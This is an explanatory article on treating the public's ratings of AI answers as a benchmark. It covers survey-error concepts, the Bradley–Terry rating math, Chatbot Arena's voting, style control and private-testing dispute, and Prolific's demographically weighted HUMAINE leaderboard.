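# Survey ratings as a benchmark for the quality of AI answers

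## What it means to treat the public's ratings as a benchmark

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a standard test for comparing systems. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it usually consists of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Some researchers instead show models' answers to a sample of ordinary people, ask which answers are better, and report the results much as a polling company reports an election survey. This method takes its statistics from survey research, along with most of the ways its results can mislead.

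Suppose someone asks two models whether cooked rice left on the counter overnight is still safe to eat. Model A says in two sentences to throw it away, because some bacterial spores survive cooking, and the bacteria that grow from them at room temperature can make a toxin that reheating does not destroy. Model B writes three friendly paragraphs saying that plenty of families eat such rice, that the smell is a good guide, and that thorough reheating kills any germs.

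There are at least three ways to decide which answer is better. An answer key has a single entry, "not safe", so A gets a point and B gets none. A food-safety specialist would also prefer A, but might complain that it never mentions how soon leftovers should go in the fridge. Or a researcher can show both answers to 1,000 adults and count the votes. If 540 of them pick A, its score is 54%.

That 54% measures perceived quality by estimating the share of a named population that would pick A's answer over B's after reading both. It doesn't measure the probability that A is right or how many people would fall ill from following B's advice. The public's mistakes are also unlikely to cancel out, and they might favour B's warm paragraphs. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) cites work by Hosking and colleagues in which human feedback gave too little weight to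 factual errors and favoured assertive answers. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), which had people evaluate several models over three rounds, likewise concludes that fluent language and citations shape human ratings and can mask inaccuracies.

Other requests have no answer key. If someone wants a condolence note to a colleague, the reaction of ordinary readers is close to all that matters, and an expert has little to add. Petrova and colleagues argue that standardised tests miss a model's ability to keep track of context, adapt its tone or build trust, as well as how it comes across to the people who use it. Problems arise when someone reads a score for one quality as a score for another. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI-testing bodies, tells evaluators to define in advance their "measurement construct", the abstract concept they want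 the test to capture. For a public rating, the construct has to specify which public, because quality as US adults perceive it is a different construct from quality as visitors to one website perceive it.

### From a population to a percentage

A survey starts with a target population, the group whose judgement the researchers want to describe, such as all US adults. Nobody has a complete list of US adults, so the researchers use a sampling frame, a list they can pick people from, such as postal addresses, telephone numbers or the membership of a panel company. They draw a sample from this frame and try to ask those people a question (here, to choose between the two answers about rice). Some of them give a response, and the researchers assign each response a weight, which sets how much it counts in the total.

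What researchers can claim from a survey depends on how they draw the sample. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. *Mathematical notes*, a chapter appendix in the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, explains that each selected person's weight is the inverse of that chance. If a survey picks one Floridian in 5,000 and one Californian in 10,000, each Floridian selected represents 5,000 people and each Californian 10,000. If everyone selected replies, estimates that use these weights are right on average under any probability sampling design.

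Not everyone selected for a survey replies. Bailey and Brick (2024), in *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*, a brief for a US government agency, note that high-profile political polls often get answers from only 1% or 2% of the people they contact. Bailey therefore prefers the term "random contact" survey, because pollsters choose whom to call at random but the people who answer are not a random subset of those called. In the other half of the brief, Brick defends the older distinction between probability and nonprobability samples, arguing that probability samples have continued to show fairly small biases even at low response rates.

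An opt-in panel is a pool of people who have signed up to take paid surveys. Panel companies recruit them by offering web users money or rewards. Because members are not drawn at random, a person's chance of selection is unknown, as Gallup notes about the opt-in panels it uses, and for some people it is zero. Bailey and Brick cite a Pew Research finding that 5% of US adults do not use the internet, and they think the group that would never join a panel is a good deal larger.

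Researchers who use opt-in panels often set a quota for each group, say 300 people aged 55 and over, and collect responses until every quota is full. *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples* describes this method as one of the oldest in the field and notes that, beyond the quotas, researchers have little or no control over who ends up in the sample. A quota determines how many older people take part but not which ones, so if the older members of a panel are unusually comfortable with computers, the 300 in the sample will be too.

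In survey textbooks, a stratified sample normally involves a random draw within each group. Petrova and colleagues use "stratified" for their 23,404 participants, whom they recruited in 22 demographic groups through Prolific, an online panel company. This is effectively a quota sample. Balancing the groups is better than taking whoever turns up, but a sample from an opt-in panel is still a non-probability sample.

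### Two branches of error

Survey researchers classify everything that can go wrong in a survey using a framework called total survey error. The framework goes back to the 1940s, and Groves and Lyberg's review *Total survey error* describes it as the central organising structure of their field. It divides errors into representation errors, where the people who answered differ from the target population, and measurement errors, where their answers differ from what the researchers wanted to know. Pennay (2014), in *Introducing the Total Survey Error framework*, draws these branches as two chains that meet in the final dataset. One runs from the target population through the sampling frame and sample to the completed interviews, and the other runs from the construct through the question to the response.

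The representation branch further divides into coverage error (the frame leaves people out), sampling error (the people drawn differ by chance from the rest of the frame) and nonresponse error (some of the people drawn do not answer). A famous polling failure shows why the division is useful. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* posted ballots to 10 million Americans to predict that year's presidential election. About 2.4 million came back, pointing to a clear win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. As Bit by Bit's *Representation* explains, the poll had no sampling error, because the magazine wrote to everyone on its list. It had coverage error because the names came mainly from telephone directories and car registrations, when telephones and cars were for the better off. It also had nonresponse error because Landon's supporters were more likely to return the ballot.

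The case matters for AI leaderboards because some of them advertise very large numbers of votes. If researchers could run the same survey 1,000 times, the results would differ. The variance is how widely the results scatter, and the bias is the distance between their average and the truth. Adding respondents reduces the variance but does not necessarily reduce the bias. The margin of error that pollsters report typically covers only sampling error.

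Measurement error is harder to define in rating studies than in most surveys. *TED-On* (2019) quotes Groves and colleagues, who define it as a departure from the true value. Whether someone has health insurance has a true value, but when a survey asks which answer about rice is better, the true value depends on what the study is meant to measure. A woman who picks answer B because it reads more kindly has reported her preference without error, but her choice is a mistake if the researchers wanted to find the more accurate answer. So no one can say how much measurement error a rating study contains until its designers have said what they were trying to measure, and a question that only asks which answer is "better" leaves each respondent to decide that.

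Even when it is settled what a rating should measure, people do not always report what they think. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024), which applies survey research to the human judgements used in building AI, describes the mental steps behind a response. Respondents have to understand the question, recall relevant information, use it to form a judgement, and fit that judgement to one of the options. This is tiring, and many respondents take shortcuts, which survey researchers call satisficing. Someone who has to compare two long answers may read only the opening of each before choosing. The wording of the question and the order of the items can also change the result.

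Eckman and colleagues wrote mainly about data for training models, and they point out that its purpose is to predict labels for new cases, not to estimate a percentage in the population. Studies that use public ratings as a benchmark are closer to real surveys in that respect, because they publish a percentage or a ranking and attribute it to a population. Unlike a normal poll, they also draw a sample of questions to put to the models. Ratings from a thousand well-chosen adults who compare two answers about leftover rice can establish which answer the public prefers, but they provide little evidence about which model it prefers. For that, researchers need many questions that resemble what people ask.

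### Scales and pairs

Researchers collect ratings in two main formats. In a Likert rating, respondents see a statement, such as "This answer is helpful", and mark how much they agree on a short scale, usually five points from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The study then reports an average or the share who agree. In a pairwise comparison, respondents see two answers side by side and pick the better one or declare a tie. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the best-known example, a free website where anyone can put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply before learning which models they were.

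Rating scales and pairwise votes have different weaknesses. People use scales differently, so a strict rater may give system A a 3 and system B a 2, while a generous rater gives them a 5 and a 4. Both prefer A by one point, but if the strict raters see mostly A's answers and the generous ones mostly B's, B will get the higher average. A pairwise vote avoids this problem because the same person judges both answers. However, it doesn't show how good either answer is. If both are dangerous, one still wins unless the rater calls a tie, and a narrow preference counts as much as a strong one.

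Pairwise votes also need some way of turning many separate contests into one ranking. Psychologists and statisticians had worked on this long before there were chatbots; Petrova and colleagues trace the idea to Thurstone in 1927, and the usual formula to Bradley and Terry in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives every competitor a single positive number for its strength. Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings*, which applies it to climbing competitions, states the rule. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

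P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Only the ratio of the strengths matters. If A wins 60% of its contests with B, the odds are 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5 to 1, so A's strength is one and a half times B's. Statisticians usually work with the natural logarithm of the odds, because it turns ratios into differences:

ln(a) − ln(b) = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.405

Leaderboards tend to convert log-odds into ratings like those on the Elo scale, which chess federations use. On that scale, a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of natural log-odds equals 400 / ln(10), or about 174 points. A 60% win rate has log-odds of about 0.405, which gives a lead of about 70 points. Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, describes its own rescaling as a "purely cosmetic transformation", and a reader can always undo it. The rescaling still affects how a result looks, because a 70-point lead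 sounds decisive even though four in ten voters chose the other model.

The statistical model is useful because it can predict results for pairs of AI models that few people have compared. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply to 2.25 to 1, so the formula predicts that A will beat C in about 69% of contests, before anyone has voted on that pair. This corresponds to a rating gap of about 141 points. With real data, a computer searches for the strengths that make all the recorded votes most probable. The prediction assumes that every AI model can be placed on a single scale of strength. It fails if, for instance, A beats B on coding, B beats C on style, and C beats A on both with a different set of users.

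Ties need a separate rule. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from LMSYS, which launched the site, counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. A model with 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties therefore scores 60%, the same as a model with 60 wins and 40 losses, although raters in the first case often couldn't tell the answers apart. Petrova and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that includes ties in its formula.

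A win rate also doesn't show who voted which way. The formula converts a 60 per cent win rate for A into 70 points whether nearly everyone leans slightly towards A or six people in ten always choose A and the other four never do.

### Making the sample look like the population

Weighting becomes important when the groups within a population disagree. Go back to the 1,000 adults and the rice, and suppose that the sample was too young:

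| Age group | Share of sample | Share of population | Prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 55 | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| 55 and over | 30% | 40% | 40% |

Of the 700 younger respondents 420 chose A, and of the 300 older ones 120 did, which gives the 540 votes and the raw share of 54%. Post-stratification keeps the result within each group and changes how much each group counts. The researchers multiply each group's result by that group's share of the population and add up:

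(0.60 × 60%) + (0.40 × 40%) = 36% + 16% = 52%

Equivalently, each younger respondent gets a weight of 0.60 / 0.70, or about 0.86, and each older one a weight of 0.40 / 0.30, or about 1.33. On the Elo-type scale, A's lead over B falls from 28 points to 14. The change is only two percentage points, but it means that half of A's lead was due to who happened to answer. Even if respondents had been chosen at random within each age group, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, so the remaining lead is consistent with a tie.

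The example also shows that the choice of population can change which model ranks higher. If the researchers wanted to describe a country where 60% of adults are 55 or over, the same 1,000 responses would give A only 48%, and B would rank higher.

Post-stratification can correct some very unrepresentative samples. Bit by Bit's *Who to ask* describes a study of the 2012 US presidential election by Wang, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman, who polled 345,858 users of the Xbox games console. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and the unadjusted results showed Mitt Romney winning comfortably. The researchers divided voters into 176,256 groups by sex, race, age, education, state, politics and past vote. They used a statistical model to estimate support in groups with few or no respondents, then weighted each group by its share of the electorate. The adjusted estimates came very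 close to Barack Obama's actual support. However, the researchers had unusually detailed information to weight by, including how people had voted four years earlier, and the method removes bias only to the extent that the people who take part resemble those in the same group who do not.

### Automated benchmarks and AI judges

Surveys are slow and cost money, and most published scores for language models come from other sources. An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a program scores, without a human rater when scoring. In the rice example, the program would check the model's reply against "not safe". *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute NIST, recommends such tests particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, and adds that they cannot serve every purpose.

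An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares the answers of other models. It can read open-ended replies and choose the one it prefers, as a person would, for a fraction of the price. NAAIMES counts this as a form of automated evaluation, but it differs from scoring with an answer key because the judge gives an opinion rather than applying a fixed rule. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adapts total survey error, a framework from survey research, into a "Total Evaluation Error" that separates the variation due to the judge from the variation due to the test items and the wording of the prompt. Its calculations measure how consistent the scores are, but determining whether the judge is correct requires outside evidence.

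Evaluators often use human judgements to check automated scores, and NAAIMES advises them to do so on a representative sample of the material. If those judgements come from a skewed panel, or from raters who favoured friendlier answers, an automated judge that agrees with them reproduces their errors.

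## Chatbot Arena: votes from self-selected visitors

Chatbot Arena is the best-known collection of public votes on AI answers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the website in April 2023 and ran it through LMSYS, their research organisation. They later renamed it LMArena, and it is now called Arena. Its voters are whoever visits the site and decides to use it, since nobody draws a sample or sends out invitations.

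### One vote, step by step

A visitor first enters a prompt on any topic. The site then picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, voting for B, declaring a tie or marking both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of rising standards among Arena's voters. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are visible do not count towards the rankings, and people may vote as often as they like.

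Arena discards some votes before it calculates anything. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists a filter for prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity, such as "What is your name?", which account for less than 4% of votes. Another filter limits how often the most repeated prompts can count, and removes about 10% of votes. Since September 2025 Arena has also dropped votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. *Chatbot Arena* had earlier tested such a filter on 25 users who had typed gibberish or repeatedly entered "hi", and 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the first group and wrongly flagged one of the second.

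Each remaining vote becomes one row in a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The row has a column for every model, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for the others. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won. Fitting the regression gives the model strengths that best predict all the outcomes together, which is the Bradley–Terry model in another form. Arena publishes each model's score with a rank and a "rank spread", the range of ranks the model could hold given the margins of error on all the models' scores.

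Arena also weights the votes. Since July 2025 it has given battles less weight the more often they appear. This corrects for which models the site chose to show but not, as pollsters' weighting does, for which people took part, so a hundred votes from one enthusiast can count as much as single votes from a hundred people.

### Who votes, and what they ask

By January 2024 the site had collected 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, or fewer than three each on average. About 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese. The site's makers found 600 topic clusters among the prompts, including poetry, coding and medical queries, and the largest held only 1% of the total. *Chatbot Arena* reports much less about the users. The makers expected them to be mainly "LLM hobbyists and researchers", and warned that prompts from a chat website might not reflect how people use AI in specialised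 fields.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, likewise describe a user base that leans towards developers. They point to a released set of 33,000 samples with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and the share in Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Such shifts can change a ranking even if the models stay the same, because a model that writes good Russian gains when more Russian speakers vote.

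Arena's FAQ lists AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and "everyday users" among its voters, but gives no numbers for these groups and nothing on age, sex or education. Without such figures, outsiders can't adjust the votes by post-stratification, the method that corrected the Xbox poll. Petrova and colleagues, who recruited their own raters to fill demographic quotas, criticise Arena for relying on self-selected voters. An Arena score reflects the preferences of people who visit Arena, weighted by how often they vote.

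### The makers' case

The makers built the site this way partly because most benchmarks, they argue, use a fixed set of closed questions, which can end up in the models' training data and which miss the open-ended requests people make in practice. On Arena, visitors write new prompts every day, so developers cannot prepare answers to a known list. Free access to good models gives people a reason to take part. Because visitors choose between two answers, the site does not need to agree a marking scheme with thousands of them. The large number of votes lets it rank dozens of models at once.

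Chatbot Arena's makers also compared the votes with the judgement of experts, who were graduate students at Berkeley. The students re-judged 160 random battles without knowing which models had written the answers. They used search engines to check the facts and spent three to five minutes on each battle. They agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases, and with each other in 79% to 90%. The makers attributed most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

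Such errors also affect the size of the gaps between models. In battles between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13B, the voters gave GPT-4-Turbo a win rate of 81.2%, while the two experts gave it 89.4% and 86.9%. On the Elo-type scale, the voters put it about 254 points ahead, and the experts about 370 and 329. If two models are close, the same errors could hide the difference between them, or reverse it if voters' mistakes tend to favour one style of answer.

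The prompts also repeat more than the design suggests. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that the site had sent to Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by about 20%, and 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January. A company that has many of one month's prompts therefore already has some of the prompts its models will be tested on the next month.

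### Taking style out of the score

By the summer of 2024 some of the rankings looked odd. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini was doing very well, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, investigated whether voters were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers. For each battle they measured how the two answers differed in length and in the number of headers, bold phrases and lists. They expressed the difference in length as a proportion:

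(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If A has 520 tokens and B has 500, the result is 20 / 1,020, or about 0.02. If A has 40 and B has 20, the gap is still 20 tokens, but the result is 20 / 60, or about 0.33, because one answer is twice as long as the other.

Li and colleagues then added these differences to the regression, so that it estimates a coefficient for each style feature as well as a strength for each model:

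log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + sum of (style coefficient × style difference)

The regression can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because the same model writes longer answers in some battles than in others. If the longer answer tends to win across the site, the length term accounts for that advantage, and models that usually write long answers lose some of their score.

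The rankings shifted noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B rose. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had by far the largest effect. LMArena's later extension, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and emotional tone to the regression. Its coefficient for length (0.238) was about eight times the one for headers (0.029). In that analysis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

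Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method is observational, not experimental. When a model works through a reasoning problem step by step, its answer is longer and more likely to be right, and the regression may count part of that benefit as style. It is also unclear whether the score should exclude the effect of length, because some voters may find longer answers more useful, which would make length part of perceived quality. Style control estimates what visitors would have chosen if the answers had looked alike, which is probably closer to a measure of substance but further from what they did choose.

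### Llama 4 and private testing

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena's leaderboard differed from the one people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the leaderboard version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to update its policies.

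Later that month Singh and colleagues reported how much private testing companies did on Chatbot Arena. Most of them work at Cohere, and they disclose their stake in the rankings. They combined several sources covering about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers. By their count, the main site carried 27 unnamed models from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs between January and March 2025. A company could see how each variant scored, put one on the public leaderboard and withdraw the rest.

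Companies also get data from testing, because every battle sends the visitor's prompt to the companies whose models answer it. "The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. Part of the gap came from how often the site showed each model. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from the start-up Reka got above 3.3%. The site had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps the score it earned on an older mix of prompts, which makes it harder to compare with newer models.

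To estimate the benefit of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on mixtures with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. An AI judge then compared the copies' answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. The improvement did not extend to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on which the copy with the most Arena data scored 65.9% and the copy with none scored 66.5%.

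### Why the best of many variants scores too high

Private testing can inflate a score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a company submits several identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200, and each copy gets 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires to list a model. Each copy should win half its battles against opponents of equal strength, but by chance its win rate will typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000). Near an even split, one percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the typical error is about 11 points.

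Some copies will land above 1,200 and some below, and the company publishes the luckiest. If the errors follow a bell curve, the table shows how far the best copy will exceed the true score on average:

| Identical copies tested | Best result, in typical errors above the truth | Inflation with 1,000 votes each | Inflation with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
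| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

With 27 copies, the published score would average about 1,222. A competitor that submitted a better model only once, with a true score of 1,210, would usually rank lower.

Real variants differ in quality, so part of the gain is genuine. If the true differences between 27 variants are about as large as the random errors, the winner will score about 31 points above the average variant, and about half of that lead will be due to random error.

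Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site with two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Their simulations are less helpful because the paper's figures conflict. It reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

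### The reply and the new rules

Arena replied that the 100-point figure came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table. It added that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in, and that helping companies find their best model is good. It also said that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy that had been public since March 2024.

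Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes the best of many scores gains from the variation within those margins.

Other parts of the dispute are smaller than they look. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. With other downloadable-weight models included, the total in Singh and colleagues' paper is 38.6%, close to Arena's count. Arena also pointed out that the training experiment used an AI judge instead of human votes. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena data helps on similar prompts, but not how many points it would add on the live leaderboard.

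Arena has since changed several rules. In September 2025 it began marking the scores of models that had been tested anonymously as "preliminary" until they receive enough new votes after their public release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a company that gives Arena's users early access to a model to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and requires at least 20% of battles to be between publicly available ones.

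Companies may still test multiple variants in private and withdraw the ones they don't want, although Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every result permanently. Fresh votes reduce this inflation because the company did not use them to select the model. If a model with 22 points of inflation from its first 1,000 votes receives another 2,000, and all the votes count equally, the inflation falls to about 7 points. In its reply, Arena promised to wait for 2,000 fresh votes when a company tested more than 10 variants in parallel, but its current policy requires only "enough".

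### Arena in late 2026

The academic project is now a company that sells evaluations to businesses, including the AI labs it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that this service had annualized revenue of $100 million. In October, investors led by Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures put in another $200 million and valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Selling to the labs it ranks gives Arena a commercial reason to stay on good terms with companies that care about their rank. Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check part of the calculation, but it shares the results of unreleased variants only with the companies that made them.

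Arena has also changed how it collects votes. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one chosen model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. It began counting these votes in May. The new battles contain longer and harder prompts and more coding. They also introduced two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression, much as it had for length.

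Some of Arena's newer leaderboards do not depend directly on visitors' votes. Its *Product Changelog* lists a ranking for factual accuracy in July 2026 and, later that month, one that uses AI judges trained on Arena's past votes.

Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026) reports that the main text leaderboard had 5,781,909 votes on 339 models by 11 April 2026, and that the site was renamed Arena on 28 January. The number of votes was about 24 times that of January 2024. If the votes were spread evenly, each model would have taken part in about 34,000 battles, and the typical error from chance would be about 2 rating points. The extra votes do not reduce the error from who chooses to visit the site, and nobody can say how large that error is without data on the visitors.

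## HUMAINE: a leaderboard weighted to the population

Arena's scores reflect the preferences of whoever visits the site. Prolific, the panel company, built HUMAINE to represent adults in the US and the UK. It pays panel members in both countries to compare models, fills quotas for age, ethnicity and politics, and weights the results to match the two populations. Petrova and colleagues at Prolific published the method, with results for 28 models, at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

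### Fifteen minutes with two models

Participants choose their own topic and type into a single box. The software sends each message to two models, labelled Model A and Model B, and shows the replies side by side. Participants must complete at least three rounds before they can vote. The median conversation lasted six rounds and the task took about 15 minutes, for which participants earn £2.25 at Prolific's rate of £9 an hour.

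Sending both models the same messages is a deliberate control. Petrova and colleagues argue that in separate conversations, a brief answer and a long one would prompt different follow-up questions, so the models would end up doing different tasks. But a shared message may not fit both conversations. Suppose someone asks about leftover rice, and A asks how long it was out while B answers at once. The reply "overnight" answers A's question but makes little sense as a response to B.

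During the chat, the AI model GPT-4o-mini checks for signs of low effort, such as single-word messages, pasted text or jumps between unrelated topics. It sends participants advice on how to improve, and Prolific removes anyone who gets three warnings, which happened to less than 1.6% of the sample. The monitor discourages people who only want the fee, but it also coaches everyone else, even though one-word messages are a normal way to use a chatbot.

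Prolific pairs models using a version of TrueSkill, Microsoft's rating system for matching players in online games. TrueSkill estimates each model's skill and how uncertain that estimate is, and the software picks pairs whose result is hard to predict. This takes fewer votes than random pairing, because predictable results add little information. But strong models are mostly compared with other strong models, so their raw win rates are not comparable with those of weaker models, and ties may be more common than with random pairing.

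After the chat, participants answer five questions by choosing A, B or a tie. Four concern task performance and reasoning, communication style, how fluidly the model interacts, and "Trust, Ethics & Safety". The fifth asks for an overall winner.

The four specific questions came from a pilot in which 514 Americans did six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals, and rated the models on 30 items. Most of the items overlapped. When the researchers tried to separate task effectiveness from reasoning, they estimated a correlation of 1.006 between the two. A real correlation can't exceed 1, so the estimate suggests that people were not telling them apart. Even four questions may be more than raters can keep separate. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers data up to June 2026, finds that a single factor accounts for 65% of the variation across the five answers. Most raters seem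 to form one impression and repeat it, which psychologists call a halo effect. But about 17% of decisive votes went to a model that the rater had marked down on at least one of the four specific questions.

### What 119,890 judgements amount to

Petrova and colleagues report 119,890 judgements, which is five answers for each of 23,978 comparisons. The five answers come from the same person about the same two conversations, so the sample size for the overall ranking is 23,978. Each comparison involves two models, so each of the 28 models has about 1,700 comparisons.

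The 22 demographic strata are six age groups (18–34, 35–54 and 55 or over in each country), eight ethnic groups and eight political groups. Prolific ran a separate tournament for each stratum and aimed for about 1,000 participants in each. The strata overlap, so a young Hispanic Democrat could enter three tournaments and collect the full fee each time.

The paper's figure of 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons per stratum does not fit its total of 23,978. Even at the lower number, 22 tournaments would produce 40,656 comparisons. Overlap between the strata cannot explain the difference, because each participant belongs to exactly one age group, and six age groups of at most 2,636 comparisons would hold only 15,816. The figure probably counts conversations, and each comparison has two. Halving it gives 924 to 1,318 comparisons per stratum, which fits both the total and the target of 1,000.

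The number of people is uncertain too. If 23,404 participants made 23,978 comparisons, hardly anyone took part twice, which is odd for a study that invited people to come back. An earlier version of the abstract gave 21,352 participants, but Prolific's *HUMAINE*, the post that introduced the leaderboard, gives that as the number of completed sets of feedback. Prolific's *Product Updates* reported nearly 27,000 "evaluators" for a board of 29 models in December 2025, and the June 2026 report gives 23,707 people for a board of 51. The earlier totals may have counted sessions, in which case fewer people took part.

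Each stratum has little data by either count. Twenty-eight models make 378 possible pairs, so a tournament of about 1,100 comparisons averages about three per pair. That is too few to produce a reliable ranking for a group such as Liberal Democrats from its tournament alone.

### A formula with room for ties

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model has only two outcomes. The Bradley–Terry–Davidson model adds a third. It starts from A's advantage over B, written η (eta), and a tie parameter, written ν (nu), which takes a different value for each of the five questions:

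P(A wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the three numerators, e^η + ν + e^(−η), which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the first line by the third gives the odds of a win against a loss, e^(2η), which do not depend on ν. If ν is zero, ties have probability zero and the formula becomes ordinary Bradley–Terry, with log-odds of 2η.

For two equally good models η is zero, and the chance of a tie is ν / (2 + ν). A value of 0.222 produces ties 10% of the time, roughly the rate on the overall question. It takes a value of 3.71 to produce 65%, the rate on trust, ethics and safety. Now give A an advantage of 0.3:

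| Tie parameter | A wins | Tie | B wins | Expected points for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.222 | 58% | 10% | 32% | 0.63 |
| 3.71 | 23% | 64% | 13% | 0.55 |

The expected points are the chance of a win plus half the chance of a tie. In both rows, A wins about 1.8 times as often as it loses, and the underlying gap in the model is the same. Counting each tie as half a win, as LMSYS did in 2023, would put A about 94 points ahead on the Elo-type scale in one row and 37 in the other.

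HUMAINE's published score is the sum of a model's expected points against all of its opponents, as in a round-robin tournament. With 28 models, the maximum is 27 and the average is 13.5. A model with an advantage of 0.3 over every opponent would score about 17.1 with the lower tie parameter and 14.9 with the higher one. The trust question has the higher tie parameter, so its scores bunch together even when the models differ as much on trust as on the other questions.

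### Adjusting for the rater

A's advantage also depends on who is rating:

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (1/√3) × (d_A − d_B)

Each θ (theta) is a model's baseline skill on the question, and these skills add up to zero across all the models. Each d is the sum of three adjustments to a model's skill, for the rater's age group, ethnic group and political group. Suppose A's baseline lead over B is 0.23, and the rater is a White Republican aged 60. If A's adjustments are +0.10 for age, −0.02 for ethnicity and +0.04 for politics, and B's are all zero, then d_A is 0.12. Dividing by √3 gives 0.07, so A's advantage with this rater is 0.30, as in the table. The division keeps the combined adjustment about as large as a single one, because three independent adjustments of similar size add up to about √3 times one of them.

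The model uses partial pooling to estimate the adjustments from so little data. All the adjustments on one axis, such as age, share a scale parameter called τ (tau). If the age groups disagree consistently across many models, τ grows and allows larger age adjustments. If they don't, τ stays small and the adjustments shrink towards zero, especially for groups with little data.

The model is set up to favor small differences. Before any votes are included, τ has an average of 1/12, or about 0.08. After the division by √3, an adjustment of that size turns an even match into roughly 52 to 48, excluding ties. Overriding this starting point takes stronger evidence than a pattern in a handful of votes.

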